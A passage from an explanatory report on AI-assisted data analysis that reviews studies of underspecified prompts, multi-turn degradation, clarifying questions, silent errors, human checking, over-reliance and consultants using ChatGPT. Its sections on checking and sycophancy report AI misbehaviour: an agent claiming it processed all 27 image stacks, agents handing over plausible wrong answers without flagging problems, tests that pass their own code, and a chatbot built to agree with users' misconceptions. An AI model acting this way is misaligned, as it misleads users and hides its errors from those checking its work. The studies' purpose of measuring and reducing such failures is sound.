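Yang and colleagues measured how often models fill such gaps correctly. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products), wrote prompts that each stated half of a task's requirements, and checked the outputs against all 20.

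In 41.1 percent of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98 percent of the time. The share was 70.7 percent for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9 percent for requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as warning a traveller about the weather. That is discouraging for data analysis, where many of the important rules are conditional, such as "Leave out a refund if the order was from an earlier month."

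A model that correctly guesses an unstated requirement may stop doing so after an update, so a short prompt can stop working even though nobody has changed it. When developers updated their models, accuracy was almost twice as likely to drop sharply on requirements the prompt left out as on those it stated. One 2024 update of GPT-4o made it 48 percent less likely to produce text that was easy to skim, unless the prompt asked for that. All the models in this experiment are old by now, and the stronger ones guessed better, so current models would probably do better than 41 percent.

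OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on professional tasks from 44 occupations, and many of the tasks come with files to read. The task writers had 14 years of experience on average, and graders from the same occupations rated 89 percent of the prompts as well specified. In a side experiment, the researchers cut the prompts to 42 percent of their original length on average, removing details such as where in the files to find particular data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts, mainly because it had trouble working out the context.

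The experiment used an earlier version of the task set, so its scores are not comparable with the main results, but it suggests that those results partly reflect the prompts. A novice with the same model and files would start without the sentences that a professional with 14 years of experience knew to include.

### A trial with people who described the problem themselves

Both experiments removed information on purpose. The best evidence on what people omit of their own accord comes from a medical trial that Bean, Payne and colleagues reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026). The participants didn't know which facts mattered, a problem that analysts' clients often have too.

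Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case. The scenarios included irrelevant details, so that participants had to work out what was important, as a patient would.

The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses, naming a course of action and the medical conditions that prompted it.

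| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone, given the full scenario, names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

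The models working alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases on average. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases. The control group, which had no model, had 1.76 times higher odds of identifying a relevant condition. The groups with a model did no better or worse than the control group at choosing a course of action.

The second row of the table shows where the loss happened. The average was about 95 percent with the full scenario, 69 percent in the conversation, and below 34.5 percent in the participant's answer. So roughly 26 points were lost by the time the model replied, and at least 34 more were lost after it had shown the participant a relevant condition.

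The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. University of Oxford staff wrote in a summary of the trial that users often did not know what information to provide, and they listed this difficulty first.

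The models caused some of the failures. In two conversations, the model began with a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones as the user gave more detail. In two others, it focused on a minor term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". In another 

example, from a British scenario, one model recommended part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency line in the same conversation.

When a model gives bad advice, it can be hard to say whether the user or the model failed. Two people described a brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o in very similar words, both mentioning a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency in the model, but only the second person had written that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important warning sign. The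 first left this out, and GPT-4o didn't ask about it. The biostatistician Lumley (2026) points out that learning what to ask a non-specialist is an important part of training for doctors, statisticians, lawyers and plumbers.

The largest loss came when users failed to use what the model had told them. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 percent were correct, only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. Some asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which narrow the reply and may invite agreement, a tendency the next section covers. A few steered the conversation back after a mistake.

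The experiment took place between August and October 2024, so its models are more than two years old. No newer trial appears to have repeated it with people and current models. The closest is a benchmark, *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions and follow-ups. GPT-5's score on it fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the opening question to 59.0 on the later ones. But nobody in that test had to act on the answers, so it doesn't measure whether people take up good advice. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether better models would close the gap or widen it.

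They also replaced the participants with simulated patients, played by GPT-4o. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases, far more often than people did, and they had difficulty with different scenarios. Most of the experiments in the rest of this section use simulated users, so their results may well overstate how real users would perform.

### Adding the missing facts later

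A user who forgets something can mention it in the next message. The shop owner might ask for the average order, see 78.3, and reply first that one row is a duplicate and later that refunds shouldn't count. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how well this works. They split each of 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into a general request and later pieces that each added one detail. A simulated user then gave each of 15 models at most one piece per message.

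The models did 39 percent worse on average when they received the instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received the full instruction at once. When they received the same pieces as a list in a single message, they performed about 95 percent as well as with the full instruction. The drop therefore came mainly from spreading the information over several messages, and hardly at all from rewording it. On writing database queries, the closest of the six tasks to data analysis, GPT-4.1 scored 93.0 with the full instruction, 86.5 with the list and 46.0 with the pieces spread over several messages.

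The models could still do the tasks. In the best tenth of runs they did only 16 percent worse than before, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same conversation more than doubled, to about 50 points. Laban and colleagues trace this to models answering too early. The model fills in missing details with assumptions, produces a full solution, and then builds on it even when new facts contradict it. Two messages were enough to cause the problem. It did not appear in a translation task, where the model could handle each new piece of text separately, so a user who asks for five unrelated charts in a row has less to worry about than one who keeps correcting what counts as an order.

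Newer models do somewhat better. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the tests on models from GPT-5 onward, and the average loss fell from 39 to 33 percent. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10 to 20 percent. In the benchmark *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7 percent on opening requests and 68.6 percent on second follow-ups. That difference may be partly an artefact, because the automatic judge did not receive the evidence the model had gathered earlier in the dialogue.

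Researchers disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models remain capable but misread what the user intends, and that a method for correcting this recovers much of the loss. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) applied the same three-way comparison to systems that look up documents before they answer. For some of those systems, much of the loss occurred when the question was split into conversational pieces, even if all the pieces arrived together. Training also seems to help. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, improved from 44.7 to 71.7 percent on requests revealed in pieces after learning to wait for enough information before answering.

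As a remedy, Laban and colleagues suggest that users ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then take that summary to a new conversation. Repeating all the facts at the end of the old conversation is less effective. It raised GPT-4o's average score on four tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, but the model scored 90.9 when it got the same list in a new conversation. Users should read the summary before reusing it, since it may include the model's assumptions alongside their facts.

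### Whether the model asks

This would matter less if models responded to incomplete requests with clarifying questions. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell et al., 2026) tested whether data-science agents do so. It paired each of 51 prediction tasks with a version that left the quantity to predict unclear. One original task asks the agent to predict the number of bicycle rentals, recorded in a column called "count". The altered version renames that column "val_1", adds an invented but plausible column called "val_2", and asks for a prediction of "value".

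Five models predicted the wrong column in 39 to 63 percent of runs. Their code ran without errors, and the benchmark accepted the results as valid. The researchers had made the false columns as hard as possible to distinguish from the real ones, so random guessing would do about as well, and the figures don't show that the models guess badly. The worrying result is that no model flagged the issue in more than 4 percent of its final answers, even though some had mentioned it in their working.

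The researchers then let the agents ask one question before they started, which another model answered truthfully. These are the scores for three of the five, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Clear task | Unclear task | Unclear task, one question allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.52 |

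One question recovered 60 to 90 percent of the loss across all five models, but it was difficult to get the agents to ask at the right time. With a prompt that encouraged restraint, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked questions on 94 percent of the unclear tasks in the first set and none of the clear ones. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4 never asked a question in a second set of tasks, which didn't say how the results would be scored. A more permissive prompt led the agents to ask more questions of every kind. Of the questions Claude Haiku 4.5 asked on clear tasks in the first set, 88 percent were about style.

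Other tests in 2026 also found large differences between models. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 percent of sessions with incomplete instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 percent of the way through its work, by which time it could have done a lot based on a wrong assumption. When models do ask, their questions can be very good. In *AM-Bench* (2026), an agent that had to filter bank transactions asked which company to look for, where to put the results and what format to use.

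*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for different simulated users. On information-finding tasks, two very recent models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, asked a clarifying question in 23.0 percent and 11.8 percent of cases respectively, and no other model reached 5 percent. The models asked 609 questions in total, of which only 24 percent concerned something the user had left out. Another 53 percent concerned something the user had already stated, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement.

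An agent that doesn't ask a clarifying question may still succeed by luck, which makes ordinary pass rates hard to interpret. *EgoUseBench* (2026) gave agents images from the user's point of view and ambiguous requests to pick out an item on a website. In 69 of the 78 successful runs it examined, at least two items still fitted the request when the agent made its choice. The agent had received an answer that resolved the ambiguity in only three.

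Developers can train agents to better judge when to ask for clarification. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent that asked for clarification on 85.6 percent of vague instructions. Across both vague and clear instructions, it judged correctly whether a question was needed about 84 percent of the time, so it was still wrong in about one case in six.

### Choosing between fuller prompts, questions and stated assumptions

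A fuller prompt is the most direct remedy, and it avoids the trouble with long conversations. The shop owner could write, "Give me the median order for June. Count each order number once, leave out refunds and blanks, and keep the bulk order." This takes a minute, but only if the user already knows that duplicates, refunds and blanks are a problem. A fuller prompt demands more of the user than the other remedies do, because the user has to think of each choice unprompted and know the right answer to it.

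Longer prompts are also harder for the model to follow. When Yang and colleagues stated one requirement at a time, models met it 98.7 percent of the time on average. With 19 at once, GPT-4o's average fell to 85.0 percent and Llama 3.3's to 79.7 percent. Newer models can probably manage longer lists, but it still makes sense to leave out whatever the model does by default. In the same study, an automatic search for the most useful subset of requirements raised accuracy by 3.8 percent on average and shortened the prompts by more than 40 percent. However, someone must first supply the full list and a way to check each requirement.

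If the model asks questions, the user no longer has to notice the choice, but does have to answer correctly. Suppose the model would misread the request with probability p, that a user's answer would send it wrong with probability q, that a wrong reading costs L minutes to put right, and that a question takes c minutes. Asking is worthwhile when

(p − q) L > c

With the invented values p = 0.4, L = 60 and c = 2, asking an expert who answers wrongly 5 percent of the time saves an average of 0.35 × 60 − 2 = 19 minutes. Asking a novice who answers wrongly 40 percent of the time loses two minutes on average. If the novice is wrong more often than the model would have been, asking also makes errors more likely.

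A model should look at the data before asking a clarifying question and include what it finds, for instance "Two rows have the same amount and the same order number. Should I count them once?" In one *PersonaCUABench* task, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, so all four runs failed. The run with the original request, in which the agent asked nothing, succeeded. A better question would have mentioned that only 2024 was available.

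The model can also choose an interpretation, answer, and say what it chose. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) found that some research agents do this, so it sorted 1,922 responses to vague queries into those that asked, those that stated an assumption and those that showed no awareness of the problem. For the shop, a reply that states its assumptions might read: "125, the mean of four orders, after removing one duplicate, one refund and one blank. The median is 40." This adds one sentence and doesn't interrupt the user. Recognising a wrong assumption is also easier than foreseeing it, so a user who would never have thought to mention refunds may still notice that the model has handled them wrongly.

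But the user has to read the sentence and know enough to object to it. Participants in Bean and colleagues' study saw both right and wrong suggestions and could barely tell them apart. If the model lists 15 assumptions, most people will probably skim them. The model also can't report a choice it hasn't identified, as happened with most of the answers in *Ambig-DS*.

The user can ask for the answer under each plausible reading, though this is less practical when each version takes hours to run. If the results are nearly the same, the choice of reading doesn't matter, and the user doesn't need to know anything about refunds. If they range from 33 to 150, as in the shop's case, even a novice can see that the choice matters. Five yes-or-no choices produce up to 32 combinations, so it is better to vary one choice at a time and report only those that change the result.

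These remedies don't supply the missing fact. The order number may be in another table, but a person has to decide whether the shop treats a bulk purchase as an ordinary order. If the choice is written down, a novice can at least forward it to the owner, who could probably answer in a few seconds.

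## Checking the result before accepting it

A model can address the right question and still give a wrong answer, often with no visible sign of a mistake. The code runs, the chart has labelled axes and the summary reads well. Deciding whether to accept the result takes knowledge that novices often lack.

### How a wrong analysis comes to look right

Suppose the clinics' table has 1,000 appointments. Patients got a text-message reminder for 600 of them and missed 60, or 10 percent. They missed 80 of the other 400, or 20 percent. To find out which appointments had a reminder, the model joins the table to the phone system's log, which has one row per message. The system sent a second message for 200 appointments because the patient had not confirmed, and patients missed 40 of those. The join lists each of these 200 appointments twice, so patients seem to have had reminders for 800 appointments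 and missed 100 of them. This gives a rate of 12.5 percent instead of 10, which is wrong but looks plausible.

A wrong denominator is just as hard to see. Of the 140 missed appointments, 60 had a reminder, which is 43 percent. If the summary gives this as the share of reminded patients who stayed away, it has divided by the number of missed appointments instead of the number of reminded patients.

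A leaked variable contains information that would not exist yet when the prediction is made. If staff record a follow-up call only after a patient misses an appointment, a model that uses the "follow-up call" column will predict past missed appointments almost perfectly, but it will be useless for next week's bookings because no follow-up calls have been recorded for them yet.

An analysis can also use the wrong test. The usual margin of error for the difference between 10 and 20 percent is about 4.6 points, but this is correct only if all 1,000 appointments are independent. They might instead belong to 250 patients with four appointments each, where each patient either always or never gets reminders. If the outcomes of one patient's appointments have a correlation of 0.4, the margin should be √(1 + 3 × 0.4) ≈ 1.5 times as wide, or 6.8 points.

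Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Fail Loudly*, counted such silent errors in an agent that repeatedly checks its own plans and results. The agent scored zero on 580 of 1,054 data-analysis tasks, and in 405 of those failures it delivered a normal-looking wrong answer without reporting a problem. In one case, asked to put two top-five lists side by side, it merged them without specifying which rows belonged together and produced a tidy table of 25 rows instead of five. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and a stronger model would probably fail less often.

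Stronger models still make this kind of mistake. In one case from *BIABench* (2026), a test on microscope images, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that it had processed all 27 image stacks. Its count of cell nuclei was one eighth of the reference figure, which suggests that it had merged neighbouring nuclei. It had saved 27 pictures that would have shown the problem but never opened them. *DISCERN* (2026) describes genetics software that finished normally and returned a plausible table of results, even though it had received no usable genetic data.

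### Six checks and the knowledge they need

It makes sense to start with the easiest checks, such as counting rows, because there is no point in debating a statistical test if the table has 200 extra rows.

| Check | In the clinics' analysis | Knowledge it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Count the rows before and after each step | 1,000 appointments become 1,200 after the join | That a join can repeat or drop rows |
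| 2. Compare totals, units and ranges with an outside figure | The table has 180 missed appointments, but the clinics' own records have 140 | Roughly what the figures should be, and who keeps an independent count |
| 3. Write out each rate as "x out of y" | "60 out of 140 missed appointments" answers a different question | Exactly what the manager wants to know |
| 4. Work a few rows by hand | Ten appointments, including a cancellation and one with two messages | The rules for counting, and simple arithmetic |
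| 5. Find out when staff fill in each column | They log a follow-up call only after a missed appointment | How the clinics record their data, and what leakage is |
| 6. Get the result by a second method | Recount from the original files, or compare patients within one age group | Which methods should agree, and what each one assumes |

A novice can learn to count rows in a minute. Working out a small example by hand is probably the most useful check for someone who can't read code, because they only have to compare two answers. But the example has to include awkward rows. Ten ordinary appointments with one message each would pass even if the code mishandled appointments with two, and a user needs some knowledge of the phone system to think of including one of those.

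The second method has to start from the original files, because a spreadsheet summary and a regression that both use the faulty join will produce the same inflated rate.

### What people do when they check

For *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023), Gu, Shang and colleagues watched 22 professional analysts examine work by Code Interpreter, an early data-analysis tool in ChatGPT. Eight of the ten analyses contained real errors. One left the "Nivea Men" products out of a list of the best-rated Nivea products, and another counted returned units when the question was about distinct products.

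In 41 of 52 checks, the analysts began by following what the AI had done. Once they noticed something suspicious, they often turned to the data. Many of their checks were quick. One analyst checked whether a set of percentages added up to 100, another thought 2,800 flights in a day seemed like a lot, and a third noticed that *Jurassic World* is not a Bollywood film. An analyst with no Python experience worked out the steps in a familiar database language and compared them with the AI's explanation.

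Reading the model's explanation before checking its result can mislead the analyst. One analyst used the explanation to work out what the answer should be, formed a wrong expectation, and then approved the result because it matched. It is safer to write down a rough expected answer before reading the explanation.

Since then, agents have begun to run many steps in a row, so there is more to check. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026) observed ten researchers who study how cells are arranged in tissue. Each spent about an hour analysing their own data with Claude Science, Anthropic's agent for scientific work. All ten judged the results by looking at images of the tissue and said a full explanation and the code would not be enough without images.

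Domain expertise mattered even when users had little technical experience. One biologist, who rated their comfort with coding at 1 out of 5, said they would need to see other markers (signals from particular proteins) to judge the cell boundaries the agent had drawn. Another told the agent that it had the wrong protein for one of the image channels.

Experts can also use their knowledge to dismiss a real error. In one case, the agent chose an unsuitable method for finding cell boundaries, which produced some unusually large cells. When the agent flagged them, the participant decided that "these are just big cells" and that size depends on the tissue. Checking also took effort. The same participant could not view the images properly in a familiar program until 24 minutes after the first failed attempt. Hugie and colleagues did not assess whether the final analyses were correct, so the study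 cannot show how many errors the biologists missed.

Better interfaces might make checking easier. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues, 2024) compared two designs with an ordinary chat. One laid out the assumptions, plan and code for the whole task. The other went step by step, showing the assumptions behind each piece of code. Users could edit all of these. In the clinics' case, anyone who knew the phone system would probably notice an assumption such as "each row in the log is one appointment".

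The 18 participants had experience with technical work, and the researchers told them that they were responsible for finding the AI's mistakes. Each did six tasks, which the researchers had altered until the AI failed every time without help. In 31 of the 108 attempts, the participant said the result was correct when it still contained errors. Participants needed 13 hints with the chat, 10 with the whole-task design and 8 with the step-by-step design, but differences this small could be due to chance. They felt more in control with the new designs and found checking easier, so Kazemitabaar and colleagues have good evidence about how the designs felt to use, but much weaker evidence about whether they helped people catch errors. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) has the same limit. The 12 researchers who took part said that interactive charts helped them verify an agent's work, but the study collected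 ratings and did not count the mistakes they found.

### When checking beats accepting everything

A simple formula shows how much a person's checking adds. Suppose the model is right with probability p. The user accepts right answers at rate a and catches wrong ones at rate d. After rejecting an answer, the user solves the case alone at rate h. The accuracy of the person and the model together is then

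T = pa + p(1 − a)h + (1 − p)dh

The first term covers right answers that the user accepts, the second covers right answers that the user rejects but then works out correctly, and the third covers wrong answers that the user catches and fixes. The user accepts wrong answers (over-reliance) at rate 1 − d and rejects right ones (under-reliance) at rate 1 − a.

Suppose the model is right 80 percent of the time and both users accept 95 percent of its right answers. An expert who catches 70 percent of the wrong ones and solves 80 percent of rejected cases reaches 0.76 + 0.032 + 0.112 = 0.904. A novice who catches 10 percent and solves 30 percent reaches 0.76 + 0.012 + 0.006 = 0.778. These values are invented, but they show what happens as the model improves:

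| | Model alone | Expert with model | Novice with model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p = 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.904 | 0.778 |
| p = 0.95 | 0.950 | 0.969 | 0.918 |

The better model helps both users and narrows the gap between the expert and the novice from 12.6 points to 5.0. But the novice still does worse than the model alone, and that shortfall grows from 2.2 points to 3.2 because the better model leaves fewer wrong answers to catch and more right ones to reject by mistake.

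Checking beats accepting everything only if the user fixes more wrong answers than they spoil right ones:

(1 − p)dh > p(1 − a)(1 − h)

With the values above, checking is more accurate than accepting every answer until the model is right about 98 percent of the time for the expert, but only 46 percent for the novice. Accepting everything is still risky, because at p = 0.8 one answer in five is wrong. A better policy is for the novice to pass doubtful cases to someone else. If an expert handles everything the novice rejects, h rises from 0.3 to 0.8 and accuracy rises from 0.778 to 0.808, slightly above the model's 0.8 alone.

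The formula assumes that d stays the same as the model improves. This may be too optimistic, because the remaining errors could be subtle, and people may check less carefully when they rarely find anything. If the expert caught only 20 percent of wrong answers at p = 0.95, accuracy would be 0.949, slightly below the model's 0.95. The formula also uses a single h, although the cases the model gets wrong may be hard for the person too. It ignores the time and effort of checking and treats all errors as equally serious. If one kind of error could lead to a patient getting the wrong treatment, a check might be worthwhile even if it lowered average accuracy a little.

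### Measured over-reliance and under-reliance

Studies find that people miss many of a language model's wrong answers. In an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, people who saw a model's explanations agreed with 89.2 percent of its right answers and answered correctly on 47.5 percent of the questions it got wrong, according to *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). The model was right 60 percent of the time. Together these figures imply that the people were right about 73 percent of the time, a considerable improvement on a weak model.

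People can make the result worse when the model is stronger. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Participants sometimes saw GPT-4's verdict, and the researchers chose the 20 cases so that it was right in 16.

| | Trained tutors | Other participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
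| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with the AI's verdict | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Wrong when the AI was wrong | 66.0% | 75.5% |

Both groups scored below the AI's 80 percent. The tutors rejected wrong verdicts more often than the other group did, but the figures in the table imply that they also rejected more right ones, about 21 percent compared with about 13 percent. The other group could therefore score higher even though it over-relied on the AI more. Novices in a biology trial, covered in a later section, also scored below the model alone.

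Without AI, the tutors did no better than the other participants, so this is weak evidence about experts. The AI did not cause all of the over-reliance, since people working alone got more than half of the same questions wrong. But adding a written explanation to the AI's verdict increased over-reliance, and neither it nor highlighted text significantly improved accuracy.

Doctors did better in a study by Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Forty-six physicians answered questions about skin conditions, then saw an answer from a language model with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. When they had been wrong and the model was right, they switched to its answer 64 percent of the time. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer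 65 percent of the time. (These rates differ from a and d, because each covers only the cases where the physician and the model disagreed in one direction.)

Physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no source supported the model's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the physicians' opinions of the sources were not randomly assigned, so other features of the answers may explain part of the difference. Still, the result is a reason for caution when a data analysis cites a column description or a method guide. The user has to check that the source supports the particular step, which takes much of the same knowledge as checking the step itself.

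### When the assistant agrees with the user's mistake

Closed questions, like those some participants asked in the medical trial, can lead a model to agree with the user's stated view even when that view is wrong, a tendency called sycophancy. Novices are especially at risk because they hold more mistaken views.

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to each repair two faulty programs, one that predicted people's incomes and one that predicted the quality of wine. The researchers had planted four conceptual errors in each program, such as badly unbalanced data or measurements on very different scales. Participants wrote down what they thought was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes to work with a chatbot.

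Each participant used two chatbots built on the same model, GPT-4.1, one for each program. In both, a hidden step identified the user's misconceptions. The researchers instructed one chatbot to go along with these misconceptions. The other had no such instruction and usually corrected them. When users had no misconception, the two chatbots gave about equally accurate answers.

The researchers measured how much of the gap each participant closed between the F1 scores of the faulty program and a fully repaired one. F1 rewards a program for finding the cases it is looking for without raising false alarms. Participants using the less sycophantic chatbot closed 49.3 percent of the gap on average. Those using the more sycophantic one closed 4.8 percent, a result not reliably different from no improvement. Results varied widely between people, but the difference between the chatbots was statistically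 clear.

The participants brought similar misconceptions to both chatbots and followed their advice about equally often, but the advice differed. One student asked the sycophantic chatbot about a mistaken idea, got code unrelated to the real problem, and spent several exchanges trying to make it run. The student said afterwards, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

Seventeen of the 24 did not notice the sycophancy, and on average participants rated the two chatbots equally helpful and reliable. Some blamed themselves for asking poor questions. Under-reliance also occurred. One student insisted that a program was not overfitting (learning quirks of its training data that don't carry over to new data), ignored the other chatbot's correct advice, and later rated it unreliable.

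The study had no expert group, so it cannot show how much better an expert would have done. Bo and colleagues designed one chatbot to agree and encouraged students to start from their own theories, so the result shows how much harm sycophancy can do when it occurs, not how often current products behave this way. Experts may be susceptible too. Hugie and colleagues cite a study in which 28 pathology experts gave more weight to an AI's wrong estimates when these matched their own initial errors.

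Sycophancy also breaks the reliance formula's assumption that the model's mistakes and the user's failure to catch them are separate, because the user's own belief causes both. The user says the data are fine, the model agrees because the user said so, and the user accepts the answer because it matches what they already believed.

One remedy is to ask without stating a view. "What could explain the peak on Mondays?" makes a correction easier than "The Monday peak is because of the weekend, right?" Some of the students already asked chatbots for alternatives or the weaknesses of an idea. Another student had told ChatGPT in its settings to put honesty before validation, and said the instruction hadn't worked.

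### Leaving the check to a model

A model's checks on its own work can also miss errors. Agents already test much of what they produce, but the 405 silent errors came from an agent with checking built in. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) also found agents whose programs passed the agents' own tests and then failed an independent evaluation. This is probably because a model bases its tests on the same interpretation of the task as its code. If that interpretation wrongly excludes late cancellations from missed appointments, the tests will probably exclude them too.

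A check also needs sound evidence. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) secretly altered the results that data agents got from their tools, for example by attaching the highest revenue to the wrong shop. The original table stayed correct, so the agents could have found the error by looking there. On 118 tasks, three agent systems succeeded 92 to 99 percent of the time with unaltered results and 59 to 67 percent of the time with altered ones. When the researchers altered only one result, repeating the task helped, because the second attempt could use clean data. When they kept altering results, some agents checked and still gave the wrong answer.

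A second model might catch errors the first one missed. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 and compared how well reviewers found them. A review by Claude in a new conversation was hardly better than one in the conversation that had produced the work. Two Claude reviews in new conversations together found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7 percent.

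The gain from using a second model may have come from a better reviewer rather than a different one, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. A cheaper model from another company was no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The mixed pair also missed 43 percent of the errors. The reviewed material was code, tutorials and presentation scripts, so the percentages may not carry over to data analyses, where a reviewer can also recompute the numbers.

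Someone also has to read the review. Claude Science has a built-in second model that looks for errors, and it produced 400 messages in the ten biologists' sessions. Hugie and colleagues recorded participants consulting these checks 18 times, and 13 of those were glances.

Fixed rules in ordinary software avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on the model's evaluation of its own work. Yan and colleagues built a system that blocks a merge unless the agent specifies how the rows match, and rejects a search for "United States" in a column that contains only "USA" and "Canada". It reduced silent errors from 405 to 289 on the same tasks, though it also changed how the agent found and read its files. Errors in transforming the data, which include bad joins, fell from 12.4 to 3.7 percent of delivered answers, while errors in choosing which data to use fell only from 17.6 to 15.6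 percent. Someone who knows the clinics therefore still has to decide which appointments belong in their table, even if software checks the row count.

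## What novices and experienced analysts achieve with the same assistant

Two studies come closest to measuring how much a person's background still matters when a language model does much of the work. In one, management consultants using ChatGPT performed nearly as well as professional data scientists on two of three tasks. In the other, students who began a course with more technical experience got better grades, although the whole class had the same assistant. The results seem to conflict mainly because the studies made different comparisons.

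### Consultants with ChatGPT, data scientists without it

In March and April 2024, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) ran a trial with its own consultants. *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports results for the 487 who finished. The researchers randomly gave about half of them ChatGPT with GPT-4 and a 15- to 20-minute lesson on using it for technical problems. The other half got a similar lesson on using Google and programmers' help sites. More than 60 percent of the consultants had never programmed or knew only the basics.

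Each consultant did two of three tasks, with 90 minutes for each:

- The coding task was to clean and merge two sales tables in Python and find the five customers with the highest average spending in a certain period.
- The statistics task was to find faults in a plan for predicting which couples would take out a mortgage, interpret some plots and work out probabilities.
- The prediction task was to build a model from past international football results and say how predictable each match had been.

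The researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT would be useful but would get the answer wrong if left to itself. They also had 44 of BCG's data scientists work on the tasks without AI, and set the benchmark from their results. The consultants fell short of it by these amounts, in points out of 100:

| Task | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 63 | 14 |
| Statistics | 32 | 12 |
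| Prediction | 43 | 26 |

These are large improvements, and dropouts don't explain them. Of the 573 people who started, 86 left before finishing both tasks. Even with pessimistic assumptions about who left, the gain on the coding task stays at about 47 points.

It is less clear that the consultants matched the data scientists. Wiles and colleagues say they did just as well on the coding task, on the grounds that their 14-point shortfall is not statistically significant. But the standard error is about 8 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from a 30-point shortfall to a slight lead.

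The coding score also gives credit for unfinished work, because it counts how many of ten necessary steps a person got right, weighted by difficulty. The researchers had planned to mark the final list of customers as right or wrong, but only five of the 167 people with ChatGPT (about 3 percent) got it right, and nobody without ChatGPT did.

The prediction task had no single right answer, so the score measured how close a consultant's answer was to the nearest data scientist's. A sensible but unusual model would have lost points.

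The consultants had some relevant experience. *GenAI Doesn't Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities* (Sack, Krayer and colleagues, 2024), BCG's own account of the trial, points out that consultants often clean data with no-code tools, so they knew what a correct result should look like. They could describe that result and recognise it. With ChatGPT, even those who had never programmed reached 84 percent of the data scientists' coding score, compared with 29 percent for those without it.

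They had no such advantage on the prediction task. According to Sack and colleagues, ChatGPT tended to misunderstand the goal when people pasted in the assignment without breaking it into parts.

### What the data scientists might have gained

The data scientists worked without AI, so the 14 points don't measure the gap when both groups use ChatGPT. If ChatGPT would have raised the data scientists' average by 10 points, that gap would be 24 points.

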